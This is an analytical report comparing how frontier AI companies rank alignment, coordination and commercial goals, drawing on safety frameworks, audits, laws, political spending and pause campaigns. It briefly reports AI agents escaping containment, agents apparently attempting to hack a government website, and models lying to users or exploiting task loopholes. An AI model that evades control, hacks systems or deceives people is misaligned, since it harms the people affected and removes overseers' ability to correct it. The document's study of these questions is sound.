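Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed safety plans of any frontier lab. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. Researchers first try to train a model to have the right goals, partly by using AI to help people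 judge work they could not judge alone. They then monitor and restrict the model in case the training failed.

That is an alignment program, but Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, often talks more like a supporter of coordination. In 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He has since proposed an international research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a separate body to monitor dangerous projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. At Davos in January 2026, he told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

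A promise of this kind requires no sacrifice until everyone else agrees. It may still be sincere if Hassabis sees the race as a trust dilemma and fears being the only one to hold back. Google DeepMind's safety framework reflects the same worry, warning that one company's security measures benefit society much less if other companies do not adopt them.

Google's largest act of restraint predates this debate. In 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it widely, partly because it might produce false or offensive statements. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took much of the market, and Google announced a rival within about ten weeks. The delay hurt Google badly in commercial terms, but Google did not know at the time how much it was giving up, and it was also protecting its reputation and a profitable search business. DeepMind was then a separate part of the company,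 so the decision is weak evidence about Hassabis.

Competition soon reduced that caution. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment from the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google said it was honoring its commitments. It had labeled the first release experimental, but the public could use it, and the label didn't change the model's risks. Google did better in November 2025, when it published a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro.

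In February 2025, Google also dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis helped write the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He too wants both international agreement and a lead for democracies, and it isn't clear which he would choose if he couldn't have both.

Google DeepMind's research fits an alignment-first ranking, and much of what Hassabis says fits a coordination-first one, but there is little evidence that the company has made sacrifices for either priority. Its safety research is serious, but Google's income is large enough to afford it without slowing its products, so the pursuit of profit explains the company's record about equally well.

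### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg writes in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta wants to give everyone their own superintelligence to help them pursue their goals. He contrasts this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally and automate most valuable work. He stresses the danger of concentrated power. He mentions safety but does not make alignment, coordination or defense a condition for going ahead.

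Meta's older case for open models is closer to a defense strategy. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that if AI is widely available, large institutions with more computing power can hold off smaller bad actors who use the same models. This is reasonable for threats such as ordinary cybercrime, where a bank can usually outspend a thief. It works less well for biological weapons, because one successful attacker may be enough and more computing power doesn't protect people from infection. The argument also doesn't address the risk of a model that nobody controls.

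Zuckerberg has since qualified his support. In the 2025 letter, he says that Meta must be careful about what it chooses to make open. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. The change could reflect safety concerns or a wish to earn money from models that had become extremely expensive to build, and Meta's decision is little evidence for one explanation over the other.

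In its safety framework of February 2025, Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level. A model is critical only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon. If a rival had already released a model that could help someone do this, an equally capable Meta model would not count as critical, even though it would add to the danger. The standard therefore becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes less careful. The original version of the framework also left out loss of control, which Meta covered in its testing of Muse Spark.

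Meta's most expensive decisions have aimed at building AI faster. In 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its new laboratory. It offered some researchers pay worth more than $100 million. Wang himself has co-written a proposal that warns of the dangers of a race and calls for states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. In the summer of 2025, Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

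Meta says its priority is wide access to powerful AI, and it behaves as one would expect of a company trying to catch up, so none of the three labels fits it well.

### SpaceXAI

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control the technology. In March 2023 he registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. An open letter published thirteen days later, which he signed, called on every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

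Musk gave up very little by signing the letter. xAI had no model to pause, and six months without progress at OpenAI would have helped it catch up. He may have been sincere, but a competitor with no concern for safety would also have had good reason to sign.

Musk's support for SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks, is better evidence. In August 2024 he said the state should probably pass it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. By then xAI was building some of the largest models in the world, and the bill would have applied to them.

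Musk also wants to align AI by making it as curious and truthful as possible. He expects such an AI to preserve humanity because it would find people interesting. But an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists harm the mice they study.

The company's own record on safety is poor:

- In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline and published the revision in August.
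- In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologized and blamed a change to its software. It launched Grok 4 the same week without a safety report, which followed in August.
- Around the start of 2026, users had Grok produce sexualized images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

None of these failures could have caused a global catastrophe, but they matter because preventing them would have taken little time or money. A company that refuses to delay a model by six months can argue that its rivals might overtake it, but writing a safety report before a launch would not have made xAI fall behind. Its largest expense was a data center in Memphis with 100,000 chips, which it got running in 122 days in 2024.

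Musk often sounds like a supporter of coordination in his public statements, but SpaceXAI acts like other companies that are racing to catch up and do less for safety than the leaders.

### September 12, 2026

By early September, OpenAI was already moving towards Amodei's position. In July, Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was arguing for slower development as a means of defense.

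On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. He said OpenAI would immediately work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12, days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Within hours, Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman followed, and said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Hassabis also endorsed the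 call. Zuckerberg did not, although Meta's chief scientist had signed an employees' letter in July asking the US government to prepare the means for a slowdown.

In his post, Altman promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic had. This commits OpenAI to more than agreeing with an essay would, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps the promise.

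David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, answered by daring the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. He had long opposed heavy regulation. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the American lead over China at only six to nine months and says every month counts. In August he had argued publicly with Amodei about regulation, and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

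Sacks had a point. If the leaders of the most advanced labs believe the next year is unusually dangerous, nobody is forcing them to train larger models during it. Asking for a law that binds everyone also requires less sacrifice than stopping alone, and a company that expects Congress to do nothing can ask for one without giving anything up.

The labs' best answer is that one company's restraint gains little time for the world. If three labs are spaced two months apart and the leader stops for six months, the second lab catches up after two and starts moving the frontier again, so the most capable models are delayed by only two months. If all three stop, the delay is the full six months. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement has to come from the government. Lehane had conceded three days earlier that the labs could start without it. A government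 would still help, because the labs would have to worry about antitrust law and could not bind Meta or Chinese companies on their own.

### What the endorsements changed

Eight days later OpenAI did stop, but because of an escape, not because of Sacks. It then took about two months to begin keeping Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The program is a pilot, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing Transluce, which it probably would not have done if it wanted a friendly assessor. KQED reports that in September Transluce said agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website.

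On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people's abilities in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to relax these limits as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before continuing. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

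OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. The measure is useful because labs can calculate it early in training. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that it is a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits.

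That is too harsh, since an unfinished proposal can still lead to a real limit. But until the proposal includes a number, no lab can break the rule or give anything up to obey it. OpenAI has also decided to publish how its own perplexity scores have changed, which is a real but probably small sacrifice because it gives rivals some information about its progress.

The endorsements did not move any of these companies from putting alignment first to putting coordination first. OpenAI came closest, but the July breach and Astra's abilities had started its shift before September 12, and Altman's agreement with Amodei that month made it public. OpenAI adopted its pauses, containment rules and assessors on its own, and it still calls it imperative in its proposal to continue building smarter AI.

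Hassabis had favored international coordination for years, so his endorsement did not show a new priority. Musk had asked for a pause in 2023 and then built a frontier lab, so his agreement deserves little weight unless SpaceXAI accepts a delay or a binding commitment. OpenAI could give further evidence of its priorities by naming a first threshold and staying below it while asking its rivals to accept the same one. This would risk its market position for an agreement, which a company that put its products first would be unlikely to do.

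## Company promises, safety staffing and lobbying compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened or broken promises about safety. How much this shows about their priorities depends partly on whether competitors in a similar position kept their own safety promises. Researchers have scored many companies against the same standards, and the companies can also be compared by their positions on laws and their leaders' political donations.

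### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, among them the chip designer Nvidia, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks.

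*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

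The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. xAI had not signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights can remove the developer's safeguards and ignore any agreement the developer has signed, so this promise matters for both alignment and coordination. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three questions, and no company satisfied all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the company scores they describe.

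A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. However, at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Four of the 30 questions concern the promise to add watermarks or similar labels to AI-generated images and sound. Companies that made no image or sound models usually got all four points, worth 13 percentage points, although they had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption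 on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

OpenAI's first place is compatible with its treatment of the Superalignment team. OpenAI was one of 14 companies that did not show they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The question about these teams covers more than alignment research, but it is the closest of the 30 questions to the dispute over OpenAI's computing pledge.

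The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what anyone did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, which a company would want to advertise anyway.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and focuses more on loss of control. The institute, a nonprofit, organized the 2023 open letter in support of a six-month pause. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and weighting them as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

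Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was fourth. xAI failed, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The Future of Life Institute gave the five American companies these grades:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
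| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Every company got its lowest grade, or close to it, in existential safety, which covers how well prepared companies are to keep much more capable AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe alignment as central to their work, and both got a D+. That grade doesn't prove that they rank something else higher, because the panel graded against an absolute standard, and a company could put alignment first and still be far from solving it.

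The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement. Because all four companies retreated, the retreat does little to distinguish them. It is better evidence for the coordination-first view that competition makes individual companies less cautious, although the four could also have decided separately that their early promises were badly written.

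The reviewers criticized the companies' safety frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers. Outsiders can't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. xAI had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that had breached a threshold.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, came to similar conclusions in a more detailed audit in 2025. Its researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. Like most audits of this kind, it assessed documents, so a company may act more or less carefully than its score suggests.

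The index has its own weaknesses. Several panelists campaign for regulation or have publicly called for much more caution, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The overall grade also combines very different things. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that criticism has little to do with how well the company aligns its models. The evidence also predates OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's delay and the embedded evaluators, which might raise the grades, and the summer's escapes, which might lower them.

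### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a new set of promises. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The promises' title is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

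The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise entering computer systems in unintended ways.
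2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of these layers requires a company to slow down or to stop at a specified capability. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, a modest form of coordination.

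The accord has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. On the day he signed, Amodei said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to its source. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted the text. Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had been the only one of the five frontier-lab leaders who did not endorse Amodei's call to slow down. An agreement about audits with no limit on pace suits a company trying to catch up. It could also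 reflect a sincere belief that good controls are enough. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord required much more of some signatories than of others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the external auditor added little burden for them. The Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. If xAI builds a capable one because of the accord, it will have changed more than any other signatory.

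In October, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began overseeing the accord and told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3, the task force met the companies and announced the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

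None of the deadlines had passed when the task force announced them, so nobody could yet say whether the companies had complied. They will be easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, since whether a company has an auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company sets its own minimum standards.

From their scores, Wang and colleagues concluded that governments should make later commitments precise, fit them to each company's role in the industry and let the public verify them. The accord's deadlines make it more precise. It does less well on fit, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies whose main models are far more capable than its own. To help the public verify commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making them, explaining what they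 did to meet them. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. The report would be especially useful if it included the auditor's findings verbatim.

### Staff, computing power and papers

A company that puts alignment first should devote a large share of its resources to it, at least when researchers can make good use of more resources. Outsiders have tried to measure the share of papers, staff and computing power that goes to safety. Papers are by far the easiest to count because they are public and dated, and they list their authors' employers.

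Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary widely with the definition. The Georgetown center CSET put safety at about 2 percent of all AI articles published between 2017 and 2022. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about 12 percent of the 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The second count covers a narrower field and uses a broader idea of safety, so the two figures can't be used to compare how much companies and other researchers care about safety.

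The safety share of a lab's papers can also rise without any new safety research. If a lab produces 20 safety papers and 180 papers on making models more capable, and publishes them all, safety makes up 10 percent of its published papers. If it instead keeps 150 of the capability papers secret from competitors, the safety share rises to 40 percent, even though the research is the same. Frontier labs have become much more secretive about how they build their best models, so this is a problem for anyone comparing their recent papers with older ones.

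Staff numbers are harder to get. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told Fortune that about half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to 16 by his estimate. OpenAI had well over 1,000 employees at the time, so by his count fewer than 2 percent worked on this problem. Kokotajlo was a critic who had recently left the company, and his figure excluded staff working on more ordinary safety problems, such as abuse of ChatGPT.

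Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people in November was much larger in absolute terms. To turn it into a share, an outsider would need to know how many people already worked on alignment, and how many of the transferred staff went to alignment rather than security. Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI agents do more of the research, since a team of 20 with many agents may get more done than a team of 100 without them.

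Computing power would therefore be the most informative measure, but a lab has strong reasons to keep its allocation secret, since competitors could use the figures to estimate the size of its next model. The figures would also be hard to interpret, because one training run can make a model both more useful and better behaved, and a lab can reasonably record it as either capabilities or safety work. OpenAI's two public figures of 20 percent, for the Superalignment team and for monitoring, don't help much because they are shares of different totals.

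Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem. METR has already looked at computing power and staffing inside Anthropic to study the pace of research. An evaluator with similar access to several labs could apply one definition of safety research to all of them and publish only the percentages. Those percentages would reveal very little to competitors and would be better evidence of the labs' priorities than any count of papers.

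### Positions on laws

Company positions are easier to compare when several companies have responded to the same bill. The table lists four state bills and a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

| Proposal | Main content | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plans, a means of shutting a model down, outside audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Musk in favor; Anthropic cautiously in favor after changes |
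| SB 53, California (signed in 2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI wanted federal or European rules to count instead |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed in 2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed in 2026) | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Anthropic in favor |
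| Ten-year ban on state AI regulation (removed by the Senate in 2025) | States could not enforce most AI laws | Amodei against; lobbyists for Google and Meta in favor |

Supporting a binding law is usually better evidence that a company puts coordination first than publishing an essay. Unlike an essay, a law limits both the company and its rivals, and it still applies when the company gets a new chief executive or falls behind.

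The strength of the test depends on the bill. If a law would cost a company $100 million and the company's support raises the chance of passage from 50 to 60 percent, that support costs the company $10 million on average. If the bill has no chance of passing, support costs nothing. A company also gives up little by supporting a law that requires what the company already does.

By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 was useful but required little sacrifice, because the company already published a safety framework and reports on its models. SB 1047 was a harder test. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, especially the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they accepted some of its requests, it wrote in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that put coordination first would probably have been more enthusiastic.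 Amodei's explanation is that nobody yet knew what a good law should require. His opposition to a ban on state laws is consistent with this, since without a ban the states could continue to experiment while Congress did nothing.

OpenAI's position has changed more. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. This could be a step towards coordination, because one law would cover every American lab. But it could also weaken regulation if the national law stopped states from adding stricter rules. Amodei demands that federal law be only a minimum, which would leave states free to add them.

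The reviewers for the AI Safety Index were not convinced that the companies' lobbying matched their public warnings, and they urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their statements on safety. Google DeepMind's Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone joined in, but Google opposed SB 1047 and lobbied to prevent the states from regulating AI. Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbying, and a company could oppose a patchwork of state laws while supporting an international agreement. Still, a company that wanted binding limits would probably ask for a strong federal law in exchange for blocking state laws.

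### Political spending

Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

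Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used for elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a large gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money for elections.

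The networks' largest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of official records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but opponents of regulation gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

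Winning that seat may not have been Leading the Future's main purpose. Sledge compares the AI groups to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favored regulation. If other legislators expect the same treatment, a few million dollars spent on one race can discourage bills in many states. But by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Public anger about data centers and jobs had made the industry's support a liability. Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

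*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs opposed to state rules as "backed by OpenAI", but Sledge names the donors as OpenAI's president, Brockman, and its investors, not the company. Brockman's money is primarily evidence of his own priorities. He is still hard to separate from the company, since he signed the White House accord for OpenAI and, in November, he and Altman proposed shared limits on superintelligence.

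Leading the Future asks for a light federal law, and it spent millions to defeat a legislator whose bill mostly required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Brockman could argue that the donations are consistent with the proposal because he wants one national or international system instead of fifty state laws, but the group's record makes that argument less convincing.

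Public First's spending fits the priorities Anthropic's leaders claim, but it is limited evidence that they hold those priorities. Amodei's $1 million gift is a small sacrifice for the head of a company that raised $81 billion when it went public. Anthropic's larger gifts could also be a commercial investment, if the laws Public First supports would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself.

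### Do the leading companies gain from rules?

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that ends up serving the industry it was meant to restrain. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear.

The argument has a solid basis. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.05 percent of it, and one with revenue of $100 million pays 10 percent. Large companies also have the staff to advise legislators, so a law may end up requiring what those companies already do. One of the companies reportedly wrote the first draft of its own obligations under the accord. Rules that restrict open-weight models could remove the cheapest competition. All of this can happen even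 when a company is sincere, because people find it easier to believe a rule is necessary when they benefit from it.

Supporters of regulation reply that legislators can exempt small companies, and largely have. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The main duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the company in the example above would pay nothing. These exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the one about challengers, because a company just above the threshold still pays a larger share of its revenue than the leaders do.

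The companies' own behavior also weakens the capture argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have been a strange choice if the bill had favored the largest developers. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in many young companies, may sincerely fear that regulation would crush start-ups, but Brockman helps run one of the companies that regulation would supposedly protect. The simplest explanation is that most of the leading companies expect to lose more than they gain from binding rules. Anthropic may be an exception, because it sells its models partly on their reputation for safety and would suffer less from a rule it already follows.

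Even if Anthropic does benefit, the rules could still be good. Airlines with excellent maintenance gain when regulators ground careless competitors, and passengers gain too. Outsiders can judge whether a company is seeking safety or protection from competitors by the details it lobbies for. For instance, a waiting period for new models preserves the leader's advantage if every company has to wait after each improvement to its own models. If the wait applies only to models better than any existing one, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. It would be hard to accuse a leading company of regulatory capture if it lobbied for the second version.

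## Campaigners for a halt

Campaigners for a halt conclude that governments must stop frontier development, now that the leading labs have weakened their promises to pause unilaterally. MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute work for this mainly by writing, advertising and talking to politicians. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes volunteers in many countries to protest legally and lobby their representatives. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

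### What should stop, and for how long

The groups agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon, but they want to stop different things. The table also includes a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

| Proposal | What should stop | Who would stop it | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | A mature science of alignment and controls on other dangers, perhaps after decades |
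| ControlAI | Superintelligence | Individual countries first, then international institutions | At least 20 years, then a science of controllable AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Left open | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general models | States, through a treaty | Knowledge of how to build them safely, under democratic control |
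| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI, including existing models | Governments | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI temporarily | A new federal department | For advanced AI, new safety rules |

The Future of Life Institute set out its position in October 2025 in the Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it that year, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. They range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

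The statement attracted such varied signers partly because it leaves out who would enforce the ban, how anyone would detect violations and who would decide whether scientists agree. Signing also required little sacrifice from most of them. The signatures are good evidence that people across the political spectrum fear superintelligence, but weak evidence that they would accept chip inspections or slower economic growth to prevent it.

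A ban on superintelligence also leaves open how much other development has to stop. Developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce, so a government has to set its limit some distance below the point where AI becomes dangerous. A lower limit is safer but prevents more useful work. How much banning superintelligence differs in practice from halting frontier AI depends largely on where governments set that limit.

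### The argument for stopping first

Most of these campaigners argue that alignment is far from solved, that a race leaves no time to solve it, and that states could verify a halt. They conclude that states should agree to stop first and solve alignment afterwards.

Scher and his co-authors at MIRI support the claim about alignment by pointing out that nobody can read a model's weights well enough to know what it would do in a new situation. Developers also fail at problems that look easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users still get models to produce material that developers try to block, and models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) also cite events from the past summer. By their account, OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May, and the company said little about it until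 the end of July.

These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not how long better methods will take. Companies hope that AI will do much of the remaining research. Scher and colleagues reply that AI may not be able to solve the problem until it is too dangerous to trust. They admit that the plan might work if the companies were much more careful, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because people might not survive to learn from a failed attempt to align a superintelligence.

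Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Neither pause would be long enough if alignment takes ten years.

Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* against waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues give a more practical reason not to wait until AI is more clearly dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another. By then, chips will also have spread to more places, and some states may have built secret facilities.

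The claim about verification depends on present technology. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make, so inspectors know what to look for. However, in a talk that FAR.AI published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A halt also has to help researchers solve alignment, and Amodei thinks researchers had little to study before models became fairly capable. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because a halt today would leave researchers with the models of 2026 to study.

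### MIRI's draft agreement

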